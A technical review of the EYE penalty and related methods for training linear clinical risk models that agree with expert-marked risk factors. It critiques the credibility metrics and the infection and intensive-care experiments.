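The KL divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, so Wang and colleagues average them to get the symmetric KL divergence. A lower value means a more credible model. For example, if the weights are 1.7 and 0.3 on the known features and 0 elsewhere, p is (0.85, 0.15, 0, 0), the two divergences are 0.27 and 0.34, and their average is 0.30.

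If a group has no known features, r contains no 1s and can't be divided by its total, which is zero. For such a group, Wang and colleagues compare the weights with every list that puts all the weight on a single feature, and report the lowest divergence. This favours a model that uses only one feature from the group, no matter which.

The formula gives an infinite score whenever qᵢ is 0 and pᵢ is not, because of the term pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). Every unmarked feature has a 0 in q, so any nonzero weight on the drip code makes the whole score infinite. Leaving small weights in the model instead of exact zeros doesn't help, because the zeros that cause the problem are in the experts' list. Wang and colleagues report finite averages for every penalty they tried, so their program must have replaced the zeros with some value they don't specify, probably a small positive number.

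The symmetric KL divergence depends on the value that replaces each zero in p and q. The next table gives the divergence for the same seven models with replacement values of 0.001 and 0.000001.

| Weights (known, known, unmarked, unmarked) | Zeros become 0.001 | Zeros become 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, −1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
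| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 0, 0, 2, 0 | 6.6 | 13.5 |

Reassuringly, the drip-only model comes last in both columns. But the model with small weights on the unmarked features scores better than the model with lopsided weights of 1.7 and 0.3 in one column and worse in the other. Anyone comparing scores from two papers would need to know that both replaced the zeros in the same way.

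Dividing by the total also makes the measure ignore the overall size of the weights. Weights of 0.001, 0.001, 0 and 0 get the same perfect score of 0 as weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because a model can give small weights to a group that the experts were wrong about without getting a worse score. If all the group's weights are exactly zero, however, the total is zero and the measure is undefined.

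### Average precision on real data

Because the groups in real data are unknown, Wang and colleagues use average precision (AP) there instead, with the features ranked by absolute weight. The machine-learning library scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* page gives the standard formula:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Pₙ (precision) is the share of the top n features that are known, and Rₙ (recall) is the share of all known features that are in the top n. Recall rises only when the list reaches another known feature, so AP is the average of the precision at those points.

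Suppose a model has ten features, and the two known ones rank first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average precision (AP) is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

*JevRisk* (2026), a paper about ranking bank customers by risk, notes that the usual chance level for AP is the share of positive cases. When the positive cases are known features, this is nearly right for a list of 4,739 features but too low for short lists, where a known feature that ranks first by luck raises AP a lot. With two known features out of ten, the share is 0.2, but the AP averaged over all possible orders is 0.37. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on intensive-care data with 130 features, 16 of them known, for which the share is 0.12 and the average is 0.15.

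Sparse models raise another difficulty, since all features with a weight of exactly zero are tied. If only one of the ten features has a non-zero weight, and it is a known one, the other known feature is tied with eight others. The AP is 1 if the program lists that feature second and 0.6 if it lists it last. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), which uses AP to evaluate error detection, avoids this by adding all tied items at once. The precision for the second known feature is then 2/10, and the AP is 0.6 whatever the order. When training leaves tiny weights instead of zeros, there are no ties, but the order of the tiny weights still affects the score and may be little more than noise.

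AP can also disagree with the definition of credibility it is meant to measure. Suppose the experts marked two of the ten features, but the data support only one of them. A model that gives the supported feature its largest weight and drops the other can be credible, yet its AP may be only 0.6. Another model could get an AP of 1 by giving the marked features its two largest weights. In the *C. difficile* experiment, the model trained on only the 264 known features automatically has an AP of 1, as Wang and colleagues point out, and it would still have an AP of 1 if the experts had chosen those features at random.

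Discoveries also lower the score. If an unmarked feature is the best predictor and the two known features come next, the AP is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58. This model is no less credible under the definition, as long as the new feature isn't a stand-in for a known one. A low AP can therefore mean that the model has missed known risk factors, that the experts were wrong in this hospital, or that the data contain something new. AP is a reasonable way to compare models trained on the same data with the same list, but it doesn't work as a pass mark.

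### Signs, sizes and degrees of belief

The oddest model in the tables has weights of 3 and −1 on the known features. It meets the structure constraint, its AP within the group is 1, and its symmetric KL divergence is lower than that of the model with weights of 1.7 and 0.3. But its negative weight lowers a patient's risk score if they have a pharmacy order for antibiotics. This makes no difference while every patient with an order also has a prescription. If someone forgets to enter the prescription, the score of a patient on antibiotics falls by one point when it should rise by two.

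The definition allows this because r records only whether a feature matters, not the direction of its effect, and all three measures use absolute values. In the pneumonia data, for example, if doctors had marked asthma as a known risk factor, a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death would have earned credit for using it.

Wang and colleagues write that credible linear models satisfy monotonicity constraints. That is true in a weak sense, since any linear model's prediction either only rises or only falls as one feature increases, but the direction may not be the one experts expect. Counting violations, as Pazzani and colleagues did with their rule lists, would catch the −1 but miss the drip model. Each test catches a problem the other misses, and there is no obvious reason not to use both. Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally studied credibility before,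 but they cite Martens and colleagues, who had measured justifiability seven years earlier.

A score can easily include signs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes several ways to compare two explanations of a prediction. "Feature agreement" is the share of top features that the explanations have in common, and "sign agreement" counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both. An expert's list of features and expected signs could replace one of the explanations. If the expert expects both antibiotic features to raise risk, the model with weights of 3 and −1 has a feature agreement of 1 and a sign agreement of 0.5.

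An example from hiring suggests that the direction of effects can matter when comparing models. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) compares three firms' models, which use seven assessment scores to predict whether an applicant would stay for 90 days. The average rank correlation between firms was 0.293 for which scores mattered most, ignoring direction. The paper also checked, score by score, whether the same applicants gained or lost in both firms' models, and the average was −0.067, or practically no agreement. The two figures are calculated differently and neither involves experts, but someone who saw only the first would have thought the models more alike than they were.

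The definition also leaves out the size of an effect. In logistic regression, a weight of w on a yes-or-no feature multiplies the odds of the outcome by e to the power w. Suppose that, according to the textbooks, antibiotics triple the odds of infection, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.1. A model with a weight of 0.1 raises the odds by only 11%, but it still satisfies the structure constraint if that weight is large enough to count as non-zero.

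Treating knowledge as yes or no also loses the strength of the evidence. Antibiotics are a firmly established risk factor, while other features on a list of 264 may rest on one or two papers, yet each gets a 1. Wang acknowledges that a vector of 0s and 1s on the input features can't express everything experts know. The EYE penalty, the training method that goes with the definition, can accept values in between, such as 0.5, but the definition requires each feature to be either in K or not.

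A more recent paper, *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026), measures how well explanations of opaque models match domain knowledge. Because some explanation methods involve chance, the researchers run the method many times on the same case and count how often it picks out exactly the features that experts consider relevant. With two relevant features, the probability of an exact match starts at 1/4, or odds of 1 to 3. If nine runs out of ten produce this match, the odds become 9 to 1. This is a 27-fold increase, so the score is log 27, or about 3.3. The score improves on AP by accounting for how unstable the explanations are, but it still treats each feature as either relevant or not and relies on a ranking by unsigned importance.

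Asking experts for so little has some merit. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), by contrast, has language models supply the expected sign and size of every feature's weight. On the four datasets where this outside knowledge improved predictions, all twelve versions of the procedure agreed on the sign of the most important feature, such as blood glucose for diabetes, and disagreed mostly about the weaker features. Human experts may well behave differently, but if they follow the same pattern, a good compromise would be to ask them for the direction of the strongest risk factors and leave the rest as plain marks.

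### When is performance "comparable"?

Wang and colleagues consider the performance constraint met when a credible model's AUC does not differ significantly from that of the best linear model trained with another penalty. To choose one model for each penalty, they train a model at each setting of the penalty and evaluate it on 100 resamples of a validation set, drawn with replacement. They then keep the sparsest model that is not significantly worse, at the 5% level, than the best one for the same penalty. The chosen model may therefore not be the most accurate for its penalty. The final scores come from separate test data.

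Under this kind of test, almost any two models are "comparable" if the dataset is small. Suppose two models have AUCs around 0.75, about 1% of a hospital's patients become infected, and the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8 because they come from the same patients. By a standard approximation, the AUCs must differ by about 0.08 to be significantly different if the test data include 20 infected patients, but a difference of 0.008 is enough if they include 2,000. A model whose AUC is 0.07 lower would therefore pass on the smaller dataset, while one whose AUC is 0.01 lower would fail on the larger one.

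A hospital could instead decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, say 0.01 of AUC, and require evidence that the loss is smaller than that. Drug trials use this approach to test whether a new treatment is no worse than an old one. The small hospital would then need more data before it could call either model credible.

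## How can a linear model be trained to be credible?

Ridge produces dense weights and lasso produces sparse ones, so one way to meet the structure constraint is to apply ridge to the known features and lasso to the rest. Wang and colleagues call this the naive approach and propose the EYE penalty ("expert yielded estimates") instead, because the naive approach can favour the features that the experts didn't mark.

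### Ridge on the known features, lasso on the rest

Let R² be the sum of the squared weights on the known features, and U the sum of the absolute weights on the unmarked ones. The naive penalty is

(1 − β)R² + 2βU

The number β lies between 0 and 1. A higher β increases the penalty for putting weight on unmarked features and reduces it for known features.

Suppose again that antibiotics (known) and the drip code (unmarked) are identical for every patient, so that only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If the sum is 3 and β = 0.5, the penalty is smallest when antibiotics has a weight of 1 and the drip code has a weight of 2, so most of the weight goes to the wrong feature.

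This happens because a squared penalty gets steeper as the weight grows. When antibiotics has a weight of k, increasing that weight slightly raises the penalty by 2(1 − β)k per unit. Increasing the drip code's weight always raises the penalty by 2β per unit. Adding weight to antibiotics therefore raises the penalty less only until k reaches β/(1 − β), and any further weight goes to the drip code. With β = 0.5, this limit is 1, whether the two weights sum to 3 or 30.

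The size of the sum depends on λ, because a smaller λ allows larger weights. An analyst who lowers λ to fit the data more closely therefore pushes the model towards the drip code, for a reason unrelated to medicine. Raising β to 0.8 or 0.9 moves the limit to 4 or 9 respectively, but never removes it.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They drew 100 numbers between −2.5 and 1.5, used them twice to make two identical features, marked one feature as known, and labelled each case by whether its number was positive. They then trained models over a range of λ and β and computed the log ratio, which is positive when the known feature has more weight. For low β it was negative. For middling β it changed from positive to negative depending on λ. They concluded that the naive penalty fails for any β below 0.8. (When λ is close to zero, the log ratio goes to 0 for every penalty,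 including EYE, since nothing then favours either copy.)

When β was above 0.8, the known feature got more weight, but the models were considerably less accurate than EYE models when λ was large. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to a large β overemphasising the known feature. This is hard to follow, because the two features are identical, so moving weight between them can't change any prediction. The total weight must have differed too.

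### Deriving the EYE penalty

The models can be plotted on a graph with the weight on antibiotics on the horizontal axis and the weight on the drip code on the vertical axis. Models that make the same predictions lie on a straight line with a slope of −1, because any weight taken off one feature has to be added to the other. A contour joins points with the same penalty. The model on the line with the lowest penalty is where the line just touches a contour.

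The naive penalty's contours change shape as they grow. With β = 0.5, the contour for a cost of 0.5 crosses the horizontal axis at 1 and the vertical axis at 0.5, so it is wide and low. The contour for a cost of 4.5 crosses them at 3 and 4.5, so it is narrow and tall. The line touches these two contours in different places.

Wang and colleagues fix this by choosing one contour and using scaled copies of it for all the others. They choose the contour so that the line touches it on the horizontal axis, where all the weight is on the known feature. In the quarter of the graph where both weights are positive, a contour has the equation

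2βu + (1 − β)k² = c

where k is the weight on antibiotics, u is the weight on the drip code and c is the cost. Its slope at any point is −(1 − β)k/β. It meets the horizontal axis at k = √(c/(1 − β)), where it forms a corner with its mirror image below the axis. Setting the slope at this corner to −1 gives c = β²/(1 − β).

With β = 0.5, the chosen contour is 2u + k² = 1, or 2U + R² = 1 when there are more features. The EYE penalty for a set of weights is the factor t by which one has to scale this contour to reach them. Dividing the weights by t puts them back on the original contour, so

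2U/t + R²/t² = 1

Multiplying by t² gives the quadratic equation t² − 2Ut − R² = 0, and its positive solution is the EYE penalty:

t = U + √(U² + R²)

The table compares the two penalties for four ways of dividing a sum of 3.

| Weight on antibiotics | Weight on drip code | Naive penalty (β = 0.5) | EYE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.63 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
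| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the sum were 30, every number in the EYE column would be ten times as large and the order would stay the same. In the naive column, the penalty would be 450 with the whole sum on antibiotics and 30 with the whole sum on the drip code.

### What the formula guarantees

β has disappeared from the formula. Starting from a different β gives the same contour at a different size. With β = 0.8, for example, it is four times as large in every direction, and adjusting λ cancels this out. An analyst therefore has only λ to tune. To try 20 values of λ and 10 of β with the naive penalty, one would have to train 200 models instead of 20.

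EYE is also a norm, so doubling all the weights doubles the penalty, and the penalty for the sum of two sets of weights is never more than the sum of their penalties. It is a norm because it is built by scaling a symmetric shape without dents, which always produces one. Norms are convex, so with the usual error measures, training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

If the experts mark nothing, R² is zero and the formula becomes 2U, which is lasso with λ doubled. If they mark everything, it becomes √R², the square root of the ridge penalty. This has the same contours as the ridge penalty and produces the same set of models, but at different values of λ.

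The main result is that EYE gives an unmarked feature a weight of exactly zero if it is identical to a known one. Suppose the drip code has a nonzero weight u, and we move all of it to antibiotics. The predictions stay the same. U falls by |u|, which reduces the first term of the penalty by |u| and also makes the square root smaller. The extra weight on antibiotics can increase the square root by at most |u|, just as lengthening one side of a right-angled triangle by 1 cm can't lengthen the hypotenuse by more than 1 cm. So the total penalty goes down, and a model with any weight on the drip code can't be the best one. Wang and colleagues state this result for least-squares regression, but the argument requires only that the predictions stay the same, so it also covers logistic regression.

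EYE gives two identical known features equal weights, because replacing unequal weights with their average keeps their sum the same and reduces the sum of their squares by half the squared difference between them. For the four records of antibiotics in the previous section, two known and two unmarked, EYE would therefore give weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. This rules out the model with weights of 3 and −1 on the known features, which the definition allows. Like lasso, EYE does not determine how weight is split between two identical unmarked features.

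Real features are rarely identical, and the guarantees for them are weaker. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the weights of two correlated known features can be. With standardised features, a standardised outcome and half the mean squared error as the error measure, it becomes

|k₁ − k₂| / √(U² + R²) ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ

where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The bound shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. But the left side can never exceed √2 anyway, so the bound says nothing unless λ is greater than √(1 − ρ). That means a λ above 0.32 for a correlation of 0.9, and above 0.1 for a correlation of 0.99.

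A model trained with EYE can therefore still have weights with the wrong sign. Suppose the experts mark both features in the earlier example with days in hospital and days on antibiotics. EYE gives antibiotic days a positive weight if λ is 0.1, but a negative one if λ is below about 0.056.

The solution is simple when features are uncorrelated. If Z is √(U² + R²) and b is the weight a feature would get without any penalty, a known feature gets the weight b/(1 + λ/Z). The penalty moves an unmarked feature's weight towards zero by λ(1 + U/Z), and the weight is exactly zero if b is smaller than that. So EYE drops weak unmarked features but only shrinks weak known ones. Irrelevant known features will therefore usually keep small weights, which matters to a doctor who hopes for a short list.

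### How strongly does EYE favour known features?

Any corner slope between −1 and 0 would also have put all the weight on the known copy. Wang and colleagues chose −1 because it favours the known features least, and they didn't want to force weight onto them when the data supported others.

At this slope, the preference almost disappears for small shifts. Suppose antibiotics has a weight of s and no other feature has any. Moving a small amount δ of that weight to the drip code raises the EYE penalty by about δ²/(2s). For s = 3 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.0017. A lasso that penalized unmarked features twice as much would add 0.1 for the same shift. So with EYE, if the drip code predicts even slightly better than antibiotics, some weight will move to it.

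The next table shows this for an example from the previous section. Severity of illness has a correlation of 0.45 with antibiotics and 0.5 with the drip code, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. (Both weighted penalties multiply the unmarked weight by 2. λ is 0.1 for both kinds of lasso and for EYE, 0.2 for the elastic net, and 0.5 for weighted ridge.)

| Method | Weight on antibiotics | Weight on drip code | Variance in severity explained |
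|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Elastic net (β = 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.31 | 23% |
| EYE | 0.24 | 0.13 | 22% |
| Weighted ridge | 0.24 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Antibiotics only, no penalty | 0.45 | 0 | 20% |
| Weighted lasso | 0.35 | 0 | 19% |

EYE gives antibiotics the larger weight here, but the drip code's weight is still more than half as large, so the model fails a strict reading of the structure constraint. In this two-feature setting, EYE can set the drip code's weight to exactly zero only if the drip code is less strongly correlated with the outcome than antibiotics is.

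The EYE penalty favors known features more strongly when the model contains many of them. Adding a little weight to an unmarked feature raises the penalty by 1 + U/Z per unit, while adding it to a known feature with weight k raises it by k/Z per unit. The ratio of the first to the second is (U + Z)/k, which is the whole EYE penalty divided by that one weight. This ratio is 1 only when a single known feature carries all the weight in the model, as antibiotics does in the two-feature graph. With 16 known features of equal weight and nothing else, it is 4. With 264, the number in the *C. difficile* data, it is about 16, and any weight on unmarked features makes it larger.

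Wang and colleagues write that EYE introduces the least bias of the penalties they considered. This is accurate for the graph with two features but less accurate for a hospital model with hundreds, where an unmarked feature must predict considerably better than a known one to take weight from it. The strength of this preference for known features also depends on how many of them turn out to be useful, which the analyst doesn't choose. Whether such a strong preference does harm when the experts are wrong has to be judged from the experiments.

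### The alternatives

Weighted lasso multiplies each feature's absolute weight by a number of its own before adding them up. If the unmarked features have a larger multiplier, it gives an exact unmarked copy a weight of zero, as EYE does. Its weakness is on the known side. Two identical known features have the same multiplier, so it has no reason to keep both, and it can drop a recognised risk factor arbitrarily. (A table in the paper by Wang and colleagues credits weighted lasso with keeping correlated features together, but their text says the opposite, and the text is right.)

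In the experiments, weighted lasso's multiplier for unmarked features was at most three times its multiplier for known features. By the calculation above, EYE's effective ratio in the *C. difficile* model could have been five times that or more. This may be one reason weighted lasso ranked the known risk factors hardly any higher than plain lasso did. Testing weighted lasso with ratios of 10 or 20 would have made the comparison fairer.

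Weighted ridge has the opposite weakness, because it shrinks weights but never sets them to zero. A multiplier of 2 on the unmarked weight becomes 4 when squared, so two identical features share the weight 4 to 1 in favour of the known one. With a multiplier of 3, the ratio is 9 to 1. The drip code therefore keeps a smaller weight, and the doctor still has 4,739 weights to read.

The elastic net adds the lasso and ridge penalties. It produces sparse models and keeps correlated features together, but it takes no information from experts and would divide the weight evenly between antibiotics and an identical drip code. The ordered weighted lasso, which Wang and colleagues also tested, gives the first multiplier to the largest weight in the model, the second to the next largest, and so on. Since the ranks aren't known until after training, there is no direct way to reserve a multiplier for antibiotics.

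One could also choose the features before training instead of using a special penalty. Keeping only the experts' features was far less accurate in the *C. difficile* experiment, as the first section reported. A milder version removes only the unmarked features that correlate strongly with others. Wang argues in the dissertation that this also tends to reduce accuracy, because the filter uses correlations among the inputs but not the outcome. In the table above, it would remove the drip code because of its 0.9 correlation with antibiotics, regardless of which of the two predicts severity better.

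None of these methods controls the signs of a model's weights. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) introduces uniLasso, which does. It fits a one-feature model for each feature, then combines their predictions using a lasso that allows no negative weights. Each feature's weight in the final model is therefore either zero or of the same sign as in its one-feature model. In a cancer dataset with 559 biological markers and 81 patients, plain lasso chose 12 markers and reversed the sign of two, while uniLasso chose nine and reversed none. On 30 test patients, uniLasso made three errors and lasso made four.

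Chatterjee and colleagues call the uniLasso model "more credible", but they don't mean that it agrees with experts, since its signs come from the data. In the pneumonia records, asthma is associated with a lower risk of death even when considered alone, so uniLasso could give it a negative weight but not a positive one. It also wouldn't favor either antibiotics or the drip code over the other. An expert can supply the signs instead, as with the monotonicity constraints described earlier. This fixes the asthma problem but not the choice between antibiotics and the drip code.

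Sign constraints can also exclude a feature's true sign. Chatterjee and colleagues built a case in which a feature's true weight was negative, although on its own the feature showed no negative relationship with the outcome. In this case, uniLasso's test error was about twice that of lasso. They point out that cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from training, would reveal the problem. Such cases may be uncommon. For coronary heart disease, *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) reports that uniLasso used fewer than half as many features as lasso, with a test error within 0.001 of lasso's.

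### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work gets its prior knowledge from language models, which can score thousands of features in a few minutes. *LLM-Lasso* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores in a weighted lasso. A language model reads the feature names, without seeing any data, and gives each feature a penalty multiplier between 0.1 (very important) and 1 (unimportant). The method raises all the multipliers to a power η, which it chooses by cross-validation. If antibiotics has a multiplier of 0.1 and the drip code has 1, then η = 1 penalizes the drip code ten times as heavily as antibiotics, η = 2 penalizes it a hundred times as heavily, and η = 0 penalizes both equally, as in plain lasso. Unlike EYE, LLM-Lasso uses the data to set how much the outside knowledge counts.

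To test the safeguard, Zhang and colleagues replaced the names of 800 of 1,592 genes with random strings of characters. The language model's explanations for its scores were made up, but LLM-Lasso was still about as accurate as lasso. Selecting features by the scores alone was worse than selecting them at random.

According to the paper's abstract, LLM-Lasso never does worse than lasso, but the guarantee covers only the cross-validation score. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, found that it can do much worse at recovering the true weights. They simulated data with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, and varied the quality of the feature scores. When the scores were mediocre, LLM-Lasso's error in estimating the weights was up to 1.64 times that of lasso. In one such setting with 100 cases, LLM-Lasso selected irrelevant features with the top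 score 35.6% of the time and never selected relevant features with the lowest score. Random names are perhaps too easy a test, because cross-validation can detect worthless scores. It is more likely to fail when the scores are partly right.

Skinner and colleagues instead give each feature a prior probability of belonging in the model, which rises with its score. Because antibiotics and the drip code are identical in the data, the data can't distinguish a model with only one from a model with only the other, and the prior alone sets the odds between them. If antibiotics scores 5, the drip code scores 1 and both prior probabilities are small, the odds are about 5 to 1 at the method's mildest non-zero setting. The method can also give the scores no weight if the data contradict them, and it did almost exactly as well with random scores as without any. On data about kidney injury after heart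 surgery, the method selected the amount of red blood cells transfused, a recognised risk factor that the version without scores had missed.

*Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes Statsformer, which trains many kinds of models with and without the language model's scores and averages them according to how well they predict held-back data. Apart from statistical error, the average predicts no worse than the best possible mixture of its components. This is a stronger guarantee about prediction than EYE has, but a doctor can't read an average of linear models and tree ensembles, so it would not meet the definition of a credible model.

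Human experts can supply probabilities too. Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, ask them how likely each feature is to belong in the true model. Their method searches for the set of features, up to some maximum number, that minimises

squared error / (2σ²) − Σ log(e / (1 − e))

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the selected features, each with its expert probability e. A feature with a probability of 0.9 earns a bonus of log 9, or about 2.2, for being in the model. A feature with a probability of 0.5 earns nothing, and one with 0.1 costs 2.2.

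Alexander and Mortveit have not yet published any experiments, but two differences from EYE are clear from their formula. Adding a feature never increases the squared error, so the model will include any feature with a probability above 0.5 whenever there is room for it, even if it predicts nothing. The data can shrink the feature's weight but can't remove the feature. Because the formula doesn't penalize weights, it also scores weights of 1 and 1 on two identical known features the same as weights of 3 and −1.

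A penalty can also specify how large each weight should be. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* uses a version of ridge that pulls each weight towards a chosen target instead of zero, and pulls harder where the target is more certain. Suppose the targets, taken from textbooks, are 1.1 for antibiotics and 0 for an identical drip code, and the best fit needs the weights to sum to 2. Together, the weights must exceed their targets by 0.9. If both targets are equally certain, the excess is split equally, giving weights of 1.55 and 0.45. If the variance of the drip code's target is a ninth of the variance for antibiotics, nine tenths of the excess goes to antibiotics, giving weights of 1.91 and 0.09.

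Unlike EYE, this penalty doesn't produce exact zeros, and it needs a target and a degree of certainty for every feature. For *C. difficile*, that would mean 9,478 numbers instead of 264 marks. Wang and colleagues neither claim nor prove that EYE is the best penalty for producing credible models.

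## Does a credible model lose accuracy, and what if the experts are wrong?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, steering weight towards known features sacrificed little accuracy. The experiments give much weaker evidence about what happens when experts are wrong, because the mistakes in the simulations could hardly do any harm and the results on real data are hard to interpret.

### Simulated experts

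One simulation used ten groups of 30 features and marked half of each group as known. The correlation within a group ranged from 0 in one group to 0.9 in another. EYE matched the marks best at every level of correlation, as measured by symmetric KL divergence. Weighted lasso and weighted ridge also matched the marks better as the correlation rose.

Another simulation used groups of ten identical features and varied how many in each group the experts had marked, from none to all ten. EYE did as well as lasso in groups with no marked features, since the two penalties are then the same, and EYE did best in all the other groups. Lasso did worst overall because it keeps few features even when the experts have marked all ten.

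The experts in these simulations were always right. To include mistaken experts, Wang and colleagues generated 100 more datasets of 5,000 cases each. Each dataset had about ten groups of about 20 features, with a correlation of 0.95 within a group and none between groups. Every feature had a 50% chance of being marked. They drew a random weight for each group from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then split it equally among the group's marked features.

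| Penalty | Divergence from the marks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.442 | 0.900 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.929 | 0.898 |
| Weighted ridge | 1.441 | 0.899 |
| Lasso | 2.483 | 0.898 |
| Elastic net | 2.673 | 0.893 |
| Ordered weighted lasso | 3.125 | 0.900 |

Wang and colleagues take the similar AUCs as confirmation that EYE can recover from an expert's mistakes. But the simulated experts can make only one kind of mistake, which is to mark features in a group that barely affects the outcome. This is fairly rare, since only about 8% of the groups have a weight between −0.1 and 0.1. Within each group, all the true weight belongs to the marked features, so no simulated expert marks the drip code when the antibiotics are what matter.

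That mistake would barely have changed the AUC anyway. In a group of ten marked and ten unmarked features, all correlated with each other at 0.95, the average of the marked features and the average of the unmarked ones have a correlation of about 0.995, so a model could use either set and predict almost equally well. If the program had put all the true weight on the unmarked features, EYE would probably still have favoured the marked ones, and its divergence would have looked excellent, because the divergence compares the model's weights with the marks and not with the true weights.

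### Predicting infections

The *C. difficile* experiment excluded patients who were discharged or diagnosed before their third calendar day in hospital. The features included medicines, procedures, locations within the hospital and whether a measurement was missing. Each model estimated a patient's risk every day and flagged the patient if any estimate passed the alarm threshold. Wang and colleagues trained the models on the first five years of data and tested them on the most recent year.

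In the table below, a feature is "in use" if its weight is at least 1% of the largest weight in the model. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Training method | AP | AUC | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 95 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.033 | 0.764 | 550 |
| Lasso | 0.032 | 0.760 | 680 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 1,160 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 570 |
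| Ordered weighted lasso | 0.028 | 0.548 | 2,160 |
| Known features only | 1 | 0.598 | 10 |

EYE's AUC is 0.015 below the best model's. Wang and colleagues describe this as good performance but give no confidence intervals. The test year accounts for about a third of the patient-days, so it may have included around 500 infected patients. With that many, two AUCs would have to differ by about 0.016 to be significantly different, according to the approximation used earlier for small and large hospitals. EYE may therefore have met the performance constraint only narrowly. The test year also came after the training years, so the results could have shown that the credible model stays accurate for longer than the others, but three of them had slightly higher AUCs and the elastic net's was almost the same.

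EYE's AP of 0.204 is about six times that of the next penalty. Wang and colleagues call this an order of magnitude, which overstates the difference. It is less than four times the score of a random ranking, which would be about 0.056. A model would get roughly the same AP as EYE if its top 47 features were all known risk factors and the other 217 known ones came last. EYE used only about 95 features, so at least 169 of the 264 known risk factors had almost no weight. Under the definition of credibility, this is acceptable if those factors are irrelevant in this hospital.

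The other penalties ranked the recognised risk factors almost last. Their AP scores were between 0.028 and 0.033, and by the standard formula, a list with all 264 known features at the bottom would still score 0.028. An arbitrary choice between correlated features can't explain this, because it would favour the known feature about half the time. Perhaps many of the 264 features were rare or had little to do with infection in this hospital. In that case, some of EYE's advantage in AP may come from giving weight to features that the data hardly supported.

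The model trained on known features alone fits this suspicion. It had 264 features available, but only about ten had more than a negligible weight, even though a ridge penalty normally spreads weight across features. Its AUC of 0.598 may therefore understate how well the known risk factors could predict the outcome in a better-trained model.

The results for ordered weighted lasso also raise doubts about the training. One of the two versions tested penalized the 264 largest weights twice as heavily as the rest. Its total penalty is always between one and two times the ordinary lasso penalty, so it should have been able to predict about as well as lasso. Yet its reported AUC was close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

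### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The second hospital experiment used public data on 4,000 intensive-care patients, with a quarter held back for testing. Each model predicted once per patient, after 48 hours, whether that patient would die in hospital. Most of the 130 features were the highest, lowest and average values of 37 measurements over the 48 hours. Another 15 gave the most abnormal value, during the first 24 hours, of each measurement used in SAPS-I, an established severity score. Wang and colleagues marked these 15 and the patient's age as known.

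| Training method | AP | AUC | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.671 | 0.815 | 27 |
| Weighted lasso | 0.300 | 0.810 | 23 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.209 | 0.810 | 121 |
| Elastic net | 0.153 | 0.818 | 46 |
| Lasso | 0.131 | 0.823 | 29 |
| Ordered weighted lasso | 0.108 | 0.794 | 124 |
| Known features only | 1 | 0.754 | 16 |

A patient's most abnormal heart rate on the first day is often also the highest or lowest of the whole 48 hours, so the same number appears in both a marked and an unmarked feature, and the data here leave a choice between them. EYE selected the marked versions much more often than the other penalties did, and its AUC was only 0.008 below the best. With 1,000 test patients, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

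The same overlap makes lasso look worse than it is. If lasso gives its weight to the highest heart rate over 48 hours, it gets no credit, although a doctor would recognize that it uses heart rate, just as the severity score does. An AP of 0.131 therefore doesn't mean that a doctor would object to most of the model's reasons.

Using only the known features reduced the AUC by 0.061 compared with EYE. Wang and colleagues suggest that this gap is smaller than the one for infections because the other features add little. It is hard to tell, because the 15 severity features cover only the first day while most of the others cover two, so some of the gap may reflect the extra day of data.

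Wang also tried the previous section's filter on these patients' data, deleting unmarked features whose correlation with a known feature exceeded one of three thresholds.

| Method | AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Delete above a correlation of 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.789 |
| Delete above 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.782 |
| Delete above 0.4 | 0.541 | 0.760 |
| EYE | 0.671 | 0.815 |

With deletion, every gain in agreement cost accuracy. EYE did better on both counts.

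### Shuffled marks

To see what happens when experts are wrong, Wang and colleagues also shuffled the marks at random and trained EYE again.

| Task | AP, real marks | AP, shuffled marks | AUC, real marks | AUC, shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.204 | 0.031 | 0.753 | 0.748 |
| Intensive care | 0.671 | 0.589 | 0.815 | 0.792 |

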